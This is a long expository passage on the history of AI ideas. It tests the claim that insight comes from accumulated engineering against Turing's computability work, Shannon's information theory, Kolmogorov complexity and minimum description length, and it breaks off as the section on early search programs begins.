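# Insight and Accumulated Engineering as Sources of Progress in Artificial Intelligence

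## The question, and how to test it against history

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to make machines do things that require intelligence in people, such as playing chess, translating or driving a car. The field got its name in the mid-1950s, and its researchers have disagreed for about as long over what moves it forward. Some credit a few deep ideas, others the slow build-up of systems that worked and systems that didn't, and others faster computers. Each answer implies a different forecast. Progress may stall for decades and then jump if it depends on rare ideas, but it should come more steadily, and in many places at once, if it depends on accumulated practice.

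### Some vocabulary

An algorithm is a procedure exact enough for a machine to follow, like long division. In the early decades of AI, programmers mostly wrote the algorithm for a task by hand. Today they mostly write an algorithm that adjusts another program until that program can do the task.

The second program is a model. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a model broadly, as any mathematical construct that processes input data and returns output. A simple model might predict a student's test score from the day's temperature and humidity by multiplying each reading by a number, called its weight, and then adding the results and a constant. The weights and the constant are the model's parameters.

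Training means finding good values for the model's parameters, which requires a measure of how wrong the model currently is, called the loss. Suppose the right answers for five examples are 7, 5, 8, 4 and 9, and the model returns 6, 4, 11, 6 and 8. The errors are 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to a loss of 8. Many people square the errors first. The total is then 16, and the single miss of 3 contributes 9 of it, so training on squared errors penalises large mistakes more heavily. The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Google notes that the technique is much older than machine learning.

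A neural network is a model made of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Without this function, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. AI researchers use "compute" to mean the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model.

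### A comment from December 2008

On 6 December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson published a post called "Shared AI Wins" on the blog Overcoming Bias, as part of a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive. Hanson argued that groups who share standards and pool their improvements usually beat loners who start from scratch.

In the comments a reader called Jed took the side of engineering. Another reader, Don Geddis, had objected that a lot of science remained to be done. Jed answered with two projects he admired: the self-driving cars of Sebastian Thrun's group, and the work of Andrew Ng's group, whose software learned helicopter stunts from human examples. He could see no major conceptual breakthrough in either, only a run of excellent engineering ideas, well executed. Then he thought it over and partly retreated. He had been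 "too glib", he wrote. Computing and AI had perhaps produced nothing comparable to Newton's laws, but they had produced some insights that rose well above "just engineering". He named seven, which in plain words are these:

1. Information is a measurable quantity. One can put a number on how much a message tells its receiver, whatever the message is about.
2. Some precisely stated questions have no algorithm that answers them correctly in every case. Alan Turing proved this.
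3. Problems fall into classes according to how steeply the time or memory they demand grows with their size. For several kinds of reasoning and search the growth is ruinous in the worst case. Some of the proofs are outright and some rest on an assumption that nearly all specialists accept.
4. Search and optimization are basic elements of AI systems: a program looks through many candidate solutions for one that works, or for the one with the best score.
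5. Simplicity can be made exact. Harris named three versions. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces some data. Maximum entropy is the rule of assuming nothing beyond what one knows. Minimum description length favours the theory that makes the theory and the data together shortest to write down.
6. Statistical learning replaced logic as the conceptual language of AI. Researchers who had described their work as writing down facts and rules came to describe it as fitting parameters to data.
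7. Evolutionary methods keep a whole population of candidate solutions, vary them, and retain the better ones.

Surviving copies of the thread omit the commenters' names, but the replies address this one as Jed. The surname Harris is inferred from a LessWrong account, Jed_Harris, whose comments in the same debate point to the same two roboticists. The account's owner had worked at Intel, where he ran an AI lab on the chip-manufacturing side for two years, so he had seen engineering accumulate firsthand.

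Harris remarked that many of the seven are negative. Strictly, only Turing's result and the intractability proofs are, since they prove that something can't be done, or can't be done efficiently in every case. But the remark explains much of what he had in mind. An engineer whose program keeps failing doesn't know whether the program is bad or the task is impossible, and a negative result can settle the question. Harris wrote of engineers "beating their heads against a wall that the insight finally made visible".

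His other picture was of flour in the air of a garage, revealing what invisible animal is standing there. This is probably a nod to Carl Sagan's parable of the man who claims to keep an invisible dragon in his garage. The flour stands for all the systems people have built, both failures and successes. A single grain reveals little, but the pattern of where many grains settle shows an outline. The insight is the moment when someone recognises the animal.

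### Three claims that people run together

In this report, an insight is a new general understanding, stated as a concept, a theorem or a regularity, that changes what people build or attempt across many problems. Accumulated engineering is the stock of working systems, failed systems, techniques and measurements that people build up while trying to make particular things work.

They are usually easy to tell apart. Jed_Harris recalled that a colleague at Intel worked out how to watch the dynamics of a chip with a scanning electron microscope, and used this to find the source of serious manufacturing problems that nobody had been able to diagnose. The technique was ingenious and no doubt worth a lot of money, but it gave people no new general understanding of computation or of anything else.

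Harris's comment contains one claim about whether progress needs insight and another about where insight comes from. He doesn't claim anything about how much of the progress is due to insight, though readers easily assume he does.

The necessity claim is that AI would have made little or no progress without insights. Harris accepted this, and thought that researchers who tried to "muddle through" without the seven insights would be "progressing very slowly, if at all". His qualification about speed matters because Yudkowsky had just pointed out in the same thread that natural selection produced human minds without any insight. Blind accumulation can therefore work in principle, so the necessity claim has to be about what people can achieve in decades.

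Harris's main thesis is about the origin of insight, which he says "generally comes from accumulated engineering examples", both successful and unsuccessful. Someone could agree that insight is indispensable but think it comes from mathematicians who have never built anything. In a post the day after Hanson's, Yudkowsky gave an example that counts against Harris's thesis. He wrote that alchemists memorised a vast number of things one could do with acid but remained stuck, and that the work became much easier once scientists achieved insight. A defender of Harris would reply that the chemists inherited the alchemists' knowledge. Both descriptions could be accurate, so it is worth examining cases in more detail than an analogy allows.

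The claim of share is that insight accounts for most of the gains. Jed Harris didn't say this, and elsewhere he leaned toward the opposite view, writing that most human innovations, including tall buildings and rockets, come from incremental accumulation. Hanson said much the same in a 2011 public debate with Yudkowsky, describing innovation as usually a few good ideas followed by lots of detail. Compute could also account for the largest share.

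Shares of credit are also hard to define arithmetically. If a new method cuts the compute a task needs by a factor of ten, and new chips supply ten times as much compute for the same money, together they give a hundredfold improvement. Without the method, only a tenfold improvement is left, so the method seems responsible for 90 percent of the result. The same calculation also gives the chips 90 percent. Both calculations are correct, but contributions that multiply don't divide into shares that add up to a whole, so a high figure for one cause doesn't imply a low figure for another.

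Thrun's cars show why it helps to consider the claims separately. Jed_Harris saw no conceptual breakthrough in them, but in another comment traced the same work to Bayesian methods, which revise probabilities as evidence comes in. The rule behind those methods dates from the eighteenth century, so Thrun's group could rely on engineering partly because the insight was already available. This is good evidence for the claim of necessity, but it fits poorly with the claim of origin, since Thomas Bayes was a clergyman interested in probability, and it neither supports nor weakens the claim of share.

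### Four questions for every case

The thesis includes the word "generally," so one counterexample won't refute it. Harris also wrote that "most" of the seven insights on his list trace quite directly to engineers who had worked on related problems for decades. If four or more turn out to have no serious engineering work behind them, he was wrong about his own examples. Checking this requires asking the same questions about each insight.

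*What problem were the discoverers working on?* Someone trying to send more messages down a telephone line is working on a different problem from someone trying to settle a question in the foundations of mathematics, even if they arrive at similar equations. Letters, job descriptions and the opening pages of the original papers are better evidence of the problem than recollections from decades later.

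*Which built systems had succeeded or failed before?* A system counts only if the discoverer knew about it, at first hand or by report, because they couldn't have learned anything from a failure that nobody in their circle had heard of.

*Could the result have been reached without those systems?* This is the hardest of the four questions, since nobody can rerun history, but two kinds of evidence help. The first is independent discovery. If several people reached the same result and some of them had no contact with the engineering, the engineering wasn't essential. The second is the content of the result. People who had never seen a machine could, at least in principle, have found a proof that uses only earlier mathematics. Jed_Harris raised a possible counterexample to his own thesis when he noted that Ada Lovelace sensed the potential of general-purpose computers long before anyone could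 build one. He added that such foresight was concrete because it concerned automating computing techniques already in use. So even here some practice came first, though it was done with pen and paper.

*What did the result change in practice?* Some theory simplifies systems that people have already learned to build. Harris mentioned control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine on course, as a field where people had to build the systems before anyone could find the abstractions that simplified them. Such theory can be very valuable, since it lets ordinary engineers do what only exceptional ones could do before. But if a result didn't change how people built systems, it doesn't meet the definition of an insight, however elegant it is.

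### Two traps

Hindsight makes discoveries look like single flashes of insight, because a finished result has a name, a date and often one author, while the abandoned prototypes around it leave few traces. This bias works against Harris. The natural correction is to count everything that contributed, as American defence researchers once did on a large scale. In *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson compared recently developed weapons systems with systems of similar function from 10 to 20 years earlier. They found that the improvement came largely from the combined effect of a great many innovations, only 10 percent of which existed when the older system was designed. They classed 91 percent of the contributing events as technology and 9 percent as science. Undirected science, meaning research with no application in view, supplied 0.3 percent.

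The project concentrated on contributions made after the Second World War, so its count, which seems to go heavily against theory, left out older ideas that every designer took for granted. At about the same time, other researchers traced five innovations, including the video tape recorder and the contraceptive pill, as far back as the 1850s. Research with no practical mission made up about 70 percent of the key events they found, and it peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation itself. The two groups studied different kinds of product, so their figures don't directly contradict each other, but much of the gap probably comes from how far back each group looked. Another weakness of counting is that it gives every event the same weight, even though one of the few scientific events in the weapons study was the creation of the transistor.

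Harris's list has its own selection problem. He called it "a quick sampling" and said he had no time to elaborate. He chose the items in the same comment in which he proposed the explanation for them. He also left out Bayes's rule, which he valued highly. A fair test therefore needs cases he didn't pick, including those from after 2008.

The other trap is to define engineering so loosely that no evidence could count against the thesis. Every discoverer has tried things that didn't work. If a logician's discarded proofs count as "unsuccessful engineering examples", then all thought is engineering, and Harris's claim is true by definition but empty. We can avoid this by keeping to the words "trying to make particular things work". A system counts if someone built it, or tried to, to do a particular job. Failed proofs don't count, and neither do calculations done only to check a theorem. Under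 that rule, Turing's result, published in 1936 before anyone had a working general-purpose electronic computer, starts out as evidence against Harris.

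## 1924 to 1978: Computability, information and simplicity

### Turing and the decision problem

In 1936 Alan Turing was working on a problem posed by the German mathematician David Hilbert. Hilbert wanted a definite procedure that would take any formula of first-order logic and determine, in a finite number of steps, whether it has a proof. First-order logic is the language of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is". Mathematicians can state most of their axioms in it, so such a procedure would have made a good deal of mathematics routine. They call the question of whether one exists the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*. Producing a procedure would be enough to show that one exists, but proving that none exists requires first defining what counts as a procedure, and in the early 1930s no definition had general acceptance.

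Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined computation by considering how a clerk does sums. The clerk writes symbols on squared paper. He can use only finitely many different symbols, because otherwise some would look too alike to tell apart. He can take in only a few squares at a glance, which is why we can't immediately see whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He has a finite number of "states of mind". He could leave after every step and forget everything, as long as he left himself a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note.

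Turing's machine keeps only these essentials. It has a tape divided into squares, scans one square at a time, and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table lists what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. His first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, using four states. The machine prints 0 and moves right in the first state, moves right again in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right in the fourth before returning to the first. The empty squares between the digits leave room for rough notes.

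A table like this is a finite string of symbols, so Turing could convert it into a whole number. He then designed a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it. In theory, programs could now serve as data for other programs.

This allows programs to answer questions about programs, but there are some such questions that no program can answer correctly in every case. Textbooks usually present the argument as the halting problem. Suppose someone has written a checker that always correctly reports whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input.

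1. Write a new program, called Contrary, that takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. Contrary runs the checker to find out whether P would stop if it had P's own text as input.
3. If the checker's answer is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If it stops, the checker must have answered that it runs for ever. If it runs for ever, the checker must have answered that it stops.

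The checker is wrong in both cases, so there is no such checker.

Turing's own version is a little different, because his machines were supposed to run for ever, printing the digits of some number. The defective ones, which he called circular, stop producing digits. He knew that a quick contradiction was available but worried that it would leave readers with a feeling that "there must be something wrong". So he supposed that a tester for defective machines existed and used it to build a machine H. H goes through the whole numbers in order, testing whether each one describes a sound machine. It copies the first digit of the first sound machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. Each of these steps ends, so H is itself sound and must eventually reach its own number, say as the thousandth sound machine. To write its thousandth digit, H then has to work out the thousandth digit that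 H writes, so it repeats the same computation for ever and never prints that digit. This makes H defective, which contradicts the conclusion that it is sound, so the tester cannot exist.

Turing then showed that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it ever prints a 0. For each machine he constructed a logical formula meaning roughly "this machine prints a 0 at some point", and proved that the formula is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0. Hilbert's procedure would therefore make it possible to determine whether any given machine prints a 0, so no such procedure can exist.

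### Whether failed mathematics counts as engineering

If Harris's thesis is right, this result should have depended on systems that had already been built, but the paper mentions none and cites only logicians and mathematicians. The American logician Alonzo Church had just reached a similar conclusion using a calculus of functions, without any machine, tape or clerk, and Turing added an appendix outlining why the two definitions of computability agree. Under the test of independent discovery, this is about the strongest evidence there could be against Harris's thesis.

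A defender could reply that the logicians had been doing engineering without hardware. They had built formal systems, most famously *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. They had also found procedures that solve Hilbert's problem for restricted kinds of formula. Near the end of his paper, Turing mentions the large number of these partial solutions, and he rewrites his own formulas with every "for every" and "there is" at the front so that readers can compare them with the solved cases. This does look like Harris's flour settling on the animal, since the partial solutions showed where procedures worked and where nobody could find one.

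In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that some statements can be neither proved nor refuted in the system of *Principia*. Turing noted that this result is different from his own, but he explained the connection. If every statement had either a proof or a refutation, the decision problem would be easy, because a machine could list all possible proofs until it reached one or the other. Gödel's result meant that this method would not always work.

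The reply is about half right. A procedure for a restricted class of formulas does a particular job, so the rule that failed proofs don't count as engineering doesn't exclude it. The partial solutions probably also helped to make the question look ready to be solved. But Turing's proof doesn't use them. Its central method, diagonalization, was already old in set theory, and its new element was the analysis of a clerk doing calculations. That analysis drew on practice, as Lovelace's foresight had, but the practice was schoolroom arithmetic, which had been working well, and Turing didn't learn what a procedure was from a failed prototype. Incomputability therefore stays on the list of counterexamples.

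### Whether the first computers came out of the theory

Many people believe the much stronger claim that the computer itself came out of Turing's paper. If so, the most important piece of engineering in the history of AI would have followed from an insight in pure logic.

In *What Apple and Microsoft Owe to Turing* (HuffPost, 2013), the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that Turing invented both the universal computer and the stored program in 1936, when engineers thought in terms of a different machine for each purpose. Copeland says Turing realised that electronics could make his machine fast when he saw Tommy Flowers's racks of electronic code-breaking equipment at Bletchley Park in 1944. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote the first paper on how to build such a machine in 1945, but Copeland credits him with putting Turing's idea into electronic form. Copeland cites von Neumann's praise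 for Turing from 1946 and 1949, and a colleague's recollection that von Neumann used to insist the fundamental conception was Turing's. In 1947, Turing described digital computers as practical versions of his universal machine.

The historian Thomas Haigh disagrees in *Actually, Turing Did Not Invent the Computer* (Communications of the ACM, 2014). Historians agree that the computers under construction around the world in the late 1940s took their design from von Neumann's 1945 "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC". The EDVAC was the planned successor to ENIAC, an electronic computer built by a team at the University of Pennsylvania. Haigh argues that the First Draft would have been the same if Turing had never written his paper, except possibly for a notation that von Neumann borrowed from two scientists who cited Turing.

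Haigh points mostly to details. The First Draft describes numbered memory locations and instructions made up of an operation followed by an address, and Turing's paper has neither. Turing's paper also never describes a machine altering its own instructions, though people often credit him with the idea of programs that modify themselves. Von Neumann's design allowed a program to change only the addresses in its instructions. The idea that one machine could do different jobs goes back to Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century. The projects of the late 1940s succeeded or failed depending on whether the engineers could get a large, fast memory to work reliably, first with tubes of mercury and then with cathode ray tubes.

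This argument used to be weaker because nobody knew how well von Neumann understood Turing's paper in 1945. Mark Priestley then found the typescript of three lectures by von Neumann among a colleague's papers in Philadelphia. He and Haigh published the find in Communications of the ACM in 2020, dating the lectures to the summer or autumn of 1945. In the lectures, von Neumann explains the universal machine clearly, arguably more clearly than Turing had. He uses it to make a point about what machines could compute given unlimited time, adds that the comparison with a real computer fails because nobody can wait forever, and then moves on. Turing's machine doesn't appear in his detailed writings on computer design from 1945 and 1946.

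This supports Copeland on one point, since von Neumann plainly knew and admired the theory. But von Neumann could explain the idea well and still left it out of every design document, so he probably wasn't building on it. Copeland's strongest quotations show that people saw the connection between the theory and the machines, not that they derived the machines from the theory. Groups at Harvard, Bell Labs and Pennsylvania had also started building computers without any knowledge of Turing's work. The case for influence is stronger for Turing's own computer design, the ACE, although he drew it up after reading the First Draft.

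For about a decade, the theory and the machines developed largely side by side. Haigh dates the paper's rise to the 1950s, when people trying to found a discipline of computer science needed a body of theory that belonged neither to electrical engineering nor to applied mathematics. Harris's claim about the result is narrower than Copeland's and easier to defend. Anyone who writes a tool to find faults in programs today knows in advance that, for many kinds of fault, the tool will have to restrict the programs it accepts, sometimes give up, or sometimes be wrong, and this knowledge changes what people attempt. But as von Neumann had noticed, Turing's work doesn't help an engineer whose program is merely too slow. That problem needed another theory, of how the work grows with the size of the problem.

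### How telegraph engineers came to measure information

The measurement of information has the kind of history Harris had in mind. Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories opened *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) by explaining that new transmission methods had made people want a general theory. One of these methods was pulse-code modulation, which turns a voice into a series of numbers and uses more bandwidth to better resist noise. Shannon credited earlier work by two engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, as the basis for his theory.

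Nyquist (1924), in *Certain Factors Affecting Telegraph Speed*, studied how to send telegrams faster. He examined what shape of electrical wave to put on the line and which code conveys the most "intelligence" with a given number of signal elements. Hartley (1928), in *Transmission of Information*, moved from "intelligence", which suggests something mental, to a quantity that depends only on the physical signals. He considered "information" a very elastic word and wanted to give it a more specific meaning, according to a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Ralph Hartley*. He showed that the amount of information a system can carry is proportional to the width of its frequency band multiplied by the time available.

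Hartley measured information as the logarithm of the number of possible messages. Shannon kept the logarithm for practical reasons. Adding one relay, a switch with two positions, to a group of relays doubles the number of states the group can be in, but the logarithm of that number grows by a fixed amount, so engineers can count each relay as one unit of storage. The logarithm also fits the expectation that two punched cards hold twice as much as one. In base 2, the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to his colleague J. W. Tukey.

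Counting the possible messages treats them all as equally likely, but telegraph operators had long known that they aren't. Morse code uses a single dot for E, the most common letter in English, and long sequences for Q and Z. Commercial codes replaced common phrases with groups of four or five letters. By the 1940s, operators could transmit a standard birthday greeting as a short series of numbers. People had used the statistics of language to shorten messages for a century before anyone had a theory of how short the messages could get.

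Shannon had also spent part of the war on cryptography, and finished a classified report on its mathematics in 1945. Code-breakers rely on the regularities of language too, since a completely random message gives them nothing to work with. In the 1948 paper, Shannon took his letter frequencies from a popular book on secret writing, and one of his methods for estimating how predictable English is came from cryptography.

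### Entropy and the cost of a message

Suppose a source produces symbols with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Shannon defined its entropy as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means adding up over all the symbols. Another way to read the formula is that a symbol of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 carries one bit, a symbol with probability 1/8 carries three, and H is the average. The formula was already familiar to physicists, who used it for the disorder of a gas.

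Shannon's example has four letters, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits per letter. The obvious code uses two binary digits for each letter, but writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 brings the average down to exactly 1.75. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each letter ends. Shannon proved that for any source of this general kind, a code can come as close as one likes to the entropy, and that no code can use fewer digits on average and still keep the message recoverable.

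Shannon also proved that any measure satisfying three reasonable-looking conditions must have this form. But he said that the theory didn't need this result and that the real justification for his definitions was in their implications. He was interested in the definition because it gives the right answer to a question about equipment.

To apply this to English he needed a model of English, and he built several by hand. For one of them, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He then opened the book at another page, read until he found that letter, and wrote down the one after it. Repeating this gives text in which each letter depends on the one before. When he did the same with words instead of letters, the result included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which almost makes sense. He would have liked to go further, but the labour "becomes enormous at the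 next stage". From these and other estimates he concluded that English is about 50 percent redundant, meaning that the structure of the language determines roughly half of what we write.

### Noise, and a belief that turned out to be wrong

The paper also covers channels that make errors. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one percent of them wrong. The line delivers 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon used the entropy formula to calculate this uncertainty as 81 bits a second and subtracted it from the 1,000.

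Suppose a worse channel flips 11 percent of the binary digits at random. The uncertainty per digit is 0.11 × log₂(1/0.11) + 0.89 × log₂(1/0.89), or about 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bits. Subtracting this from the one bit a digit can carry gives a capacity of about half a bit per use.

The natural way to counter noise is repetition, such as sending every digit three times and having the receiver take the majority. The following table gives the result for this channel.

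| Copies of each digit | Message bits per use of the channel | Wrong bits in a message of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 110,000 |
| 3 | 0.33 | about 34,000 |
| 5 | 0.20 | about 11,000 |
| 11 | 0.09 | about 500 |

Repetition makes errors rarer only by pushing the useful rate towards zero. Shannon proved that this sacrifice is avoidable, though he acknowledged that one would expect otherwise. At any rate below the capacity, there are codes that make errors as rare as one likes, while above the capacity there are none. The million bits could go through our channel in about 2.1 million uses with practically no errors, whereas eleven-fold repetition takes 11 million uses and still leaves 500 errors.

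A rough count shows where the limit comes from. In a long block of n digits, the noise flips about 11 percent, and there are about 2^(n/2) ways to choose which ones. Each input block can therefore come out as any of about 2^(n/2) likely versions. Since there are only 2^n possible blocks, at most about 2^(n/2) input blocks can have likely versions that don't overlap, and picking one of those conveys n/2 bits. To show that a code can nearly reach this limit, Shannon chose the input blocks at random and calculated the average error over all the codes that could be made this way. The average shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer, and at least one code must be as good as the average.

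This is a slightly awkward success for Harris. Both the problem and its vocabulary came from engineering, and it's hard to imagine a logician in 1936 asking how many bits a noisy wire can carry. But engineering experience wrongly suggested a steady trade-off between speed and reliability, and it took a mathematical argument to correct this. The argument used probability theory that had no special connection with telephones. Harris says that engineering examples "outline the issue to be understood", and Shannon's work fits that description well, although the examples didn't outline the answer.

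Engineers couldn't immediately use the answer, either. Shannon admitted that constructing a code by following his proof is generally impractical, since a random code has no structure to help the receiver decode it. The one efficient code in his paper came from Richard Hamming, a colleague at Bell who had lost patience with a relay computer that abandoned his weekend jobs when it detected an error. Hamming's blocks have seven digits, four of them carrying the message. The other three are chosen so that three different sums of digits are even, and after an error the pattern of odd and even sums gives the position of the wrong digit. Practical codes that came very close to Shannon's limit on a standard noisy channel weren't published until 1993, by a team led by the electronics engineer Claude Berrou. In those forty-five years the theory greatly influenced what engineers attempted, by giving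 them a target and a reason to keep trying, but developing the codes took a great deal of further engineering.

### The loss that trains language models

A language model is a modern version of Shannon's exercise with the book. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The standard training loss is the logarithm of 1/q, averaged over the training text, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a single token, the loss is three bits if q is 1/8 and one bit if q is 1/2.

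These are Shannon's code lengths, with the model's probabilities in place of the true ones. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's. The average cost is

H(p, q) = −Σ p log₂ q

which later writers named the cross-entropy. It equals the entropy when q matches p and exceeds it otherwise. The four-letter source gives a quick example. Someone who wrongly believed that A, B, C and D were equally likely would use two digits for each, and so would pay 2 bits a letter where 1.75 would do. The extra quarter of a bit is the price of a wrong model, and training is an attempt to bring that price down. Programmers usually use natural logarithms, which changes the unit but nothing else.

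Shannon's theory therefore explains what the loss on a training curve means, and why it can't fall to zero, since text has some entropy that no model can remove. It is less clear whether anyone needed the theory to arrive at this loss. Minimising cross-entropy on a body of text is the same calculation as choosing the parameters that make the text most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. R. A. Fisher had developed that method by the early 1920s, before Nyquist or Hartley published their work on information. Without Shannon, researchers might have trained language models on exactly the same loss under another name. They would have lacked the interpretation in bits, and probably also the habit of treating language as a source with measurable statistics, which speech engineers later used.

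### The shortest description

Shannon defined entropy for a source of messages. He discussed a computer printing the digits of π. Each digit is fully determined, so the entropy is zero, and the receiver could build a second machine to compute the digits instead of having them sent. If that's impractical, he wrote, one can ignore what one knows and treat the digits as random. But people often have only a single string of data, without access to its source, and Shannon's entropy doesn't measure how much pattern that string contains.

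Three people independently found the same answer in the 1960s. Ray Solomonoff had attended the 1956 summer conference at Dartmouth College where AI got its name. Shannon was there too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence*. Solomonoff wanted a general method for predicting how a sequence continues. In 1964 he proposed considering every program that reproduces the sequence so far and giving each one a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. The Russian probability theorist Andrei Kolmogorov published his version in 1965 to define the information in a single object. Gregory Chaitin, a student in New York, found the answer soon afterwards while trying to define what makes a string random.

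The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A very short program can print a million digits of 010101… or of π, but a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself. Switching to another programming language adds at most a fixed amount to this length, because an interpreter for the original language can be put at the front of the program, and the interpreter's length doesn't grow with the data. The definition therefore relies on Turing's universal machine, which showed that such an interpreter is possible.

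Turing's other result applies here too, because no program can calculate this complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. This second program would consist of the calculator and a few extra lines, perhaps a million bits in all, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a billion bits can print. (If the calculator were longer than a billion bits, a bigger threshold would give the same contradiction.) The obvious method is to run every shorter program and see what it prints. It fails for the reason Turing found, which is that some programs never stop and there is no general way of knowing which. One can still find upper limits, since the length of any program that prints the string is one.

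The origins of this item favour Harris's opponents. Solomonoff wanted machines that could learn, but Kolmogorov and Chaitin started from the mathematics of randomness. Reaching the definition required an earlier theoretical result but no failed system.

### Versions that people could calculate

Maximum entropy has more mixed origins. The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1957 that someone who knows only a few averages should adopt the probabilities with the highest entropy that agree with them. He later gave the example of a die whose throws average 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. Of the many sets of probabilities that give this average, the one with the highest entropy assigns the faces from one to six about 5, 8, 11, 17, 24 and 35 percent. These probabilities rise smoothly towards the high numbers and add no assumptions beyond the average.

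Shannon's paper had already given the maximum entropy rule as engineering advice. An engineer designing a code for English might want to use the letter frequencies and ignore everything else. Shannon wrote that the engineer should then design for the source with the highest entropy among those that match the chosen statistics. Jaynes, who wanted to put the physics of heat on a new foundation, turned this method for sizing a channel into a principle of reasoning.

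The minimum description length principle, the last of the three ideas Harris grouped together, came from people with practical problems. In the 1960s, Chris Wallace and David Boulton, computer scientists in Australia, were writing a program to sort objects into classes and had to decide how many classes there were. Fit to the data couldn't settle this, because adding classes always improves the fit until every object has its own class. In 1968 they proposed choosing the classification that gives the shortest total message, where the message first describes the classes and then uses them to describe the objects. Jorma Rissanen, who worked on control systems and data compression at IBM, published a similar principle in 1978. He wanted to decide how many parameters to put in a model of a process that can be observed only through measurements.

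Such a two-part code could, for example, encode a record of 1,000 binary digits, of which 110 are ones scattered at random.

- The simplest theory is that ones and zeros are equally likely. It has no parameters to state, and the data then cost one bit each, so the total is 1,000 bits.
- A better theory is that 11 percent of the digits are ones. Stating the number of ones takes about 10 bits, since it could be anything from 0 to 1,000. The data then cost half a bit each, as with the noise in the channel above, so the total is about 510.
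- A more elaborate theory cuts the record into 100 blocks of ten digits and gives each block its own percentage. This fits the accidents in the data and brings their cost down to about 415 bits. But stating 100 separate counts takes about 346 bits, so the total is about 761.

The elaborate theory fits the data best but is rejected, because its own description adds more length than it saves in describing the data. Unlike the length of Kolmogorov's shortest program, these description lengths are easy to calculate, because the user decides in advance which theories to consider. The answer therefore depends on that list, and the method will miss any pattern that isn't on it.

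The abstract definition came mostly from theorists, and the usable versions came from people who were trying to finish a program. This order is roughly the reverse of the one Harris described, although Wallace and Boulton, at least, seem to have been motivated by their own problem rather than by Kolmogorov's definition.

### Whether description length guided practice

Compression and prediction are nearly the same task. Shannon's proof includes a method for turning the probability of a message into a code word of nearly the ideal length. Rissanen helped make a descendant of this method, arithmetic coding, practical in the 1970s. It uses a language model's predictions to store a text in almost exactly as many bits as the model's total loss on that text. The receiver recovers the text by running the same model and reversing the process.

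In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used Chinchilla, a model trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs. It reduced them to 43 percent of their original size, compared with 58 percent for the image format PNG. Ziguang Li and colleagues went further in *Lossless Data Compression by Large Models* (2025), producing image and sound files about half the size of those made with the best standard formats. These results are impressive evidence that the models have learned general regularities. They are also what Shannon's theory predicts for any model with a low enough loss, whatever its designers intended.

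A stricter reading of description length counts the theory as well as the data. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, while DeepMind's test files were about one gigabyte. Sending the model with a compressed file would therefore mean transmitting far more data than sending the original file. Under the two-part code, taken at face value, such models are not worth building for any modest amount of data.

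The sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the parameters by starting with the same untrained model and the same training program. The sender encodes a first batch of text using the model's poor initial predictions, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on it before going on to the next batch. The total length of the message is the loss added up over the whole of training, plus the length of a fairly short training program, so a huge model can be part of a short description if it learns quickly. This is a good explanation of why so many parameters needn't violate the principle. It is less useful as a guide to design, because one has to train the model to find out how quickly it learns.

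Some researchers did base design decisions on description length. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp trained small neural networks with a penalty for the number of bits in the weights. But the people who built large language models mostly kept only the part of the two-part code that measures fit, which they could have taken from Fisher, and let the number of parameters grow as far as their hardware allowed. So far, the theory of simplicity has helped explain the success of these models more than it has contributed to it, so they are poor support for the claim that AI would have progressed very slowly without the theory.

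## 1955 to 1975: Search programs, and the theory that followed them

People wrote search programs for about ten years before anyone proved much about them, and most of the early theorems explained methods already in use. With Kolmogorov complexity, the theory came before the working methods.

### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

In 1955 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw began work on the Logic Theorist, a program to prove the logic theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*. Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, where they had used a punched-card calculator to print simulated radar maps for training air-defence crews.

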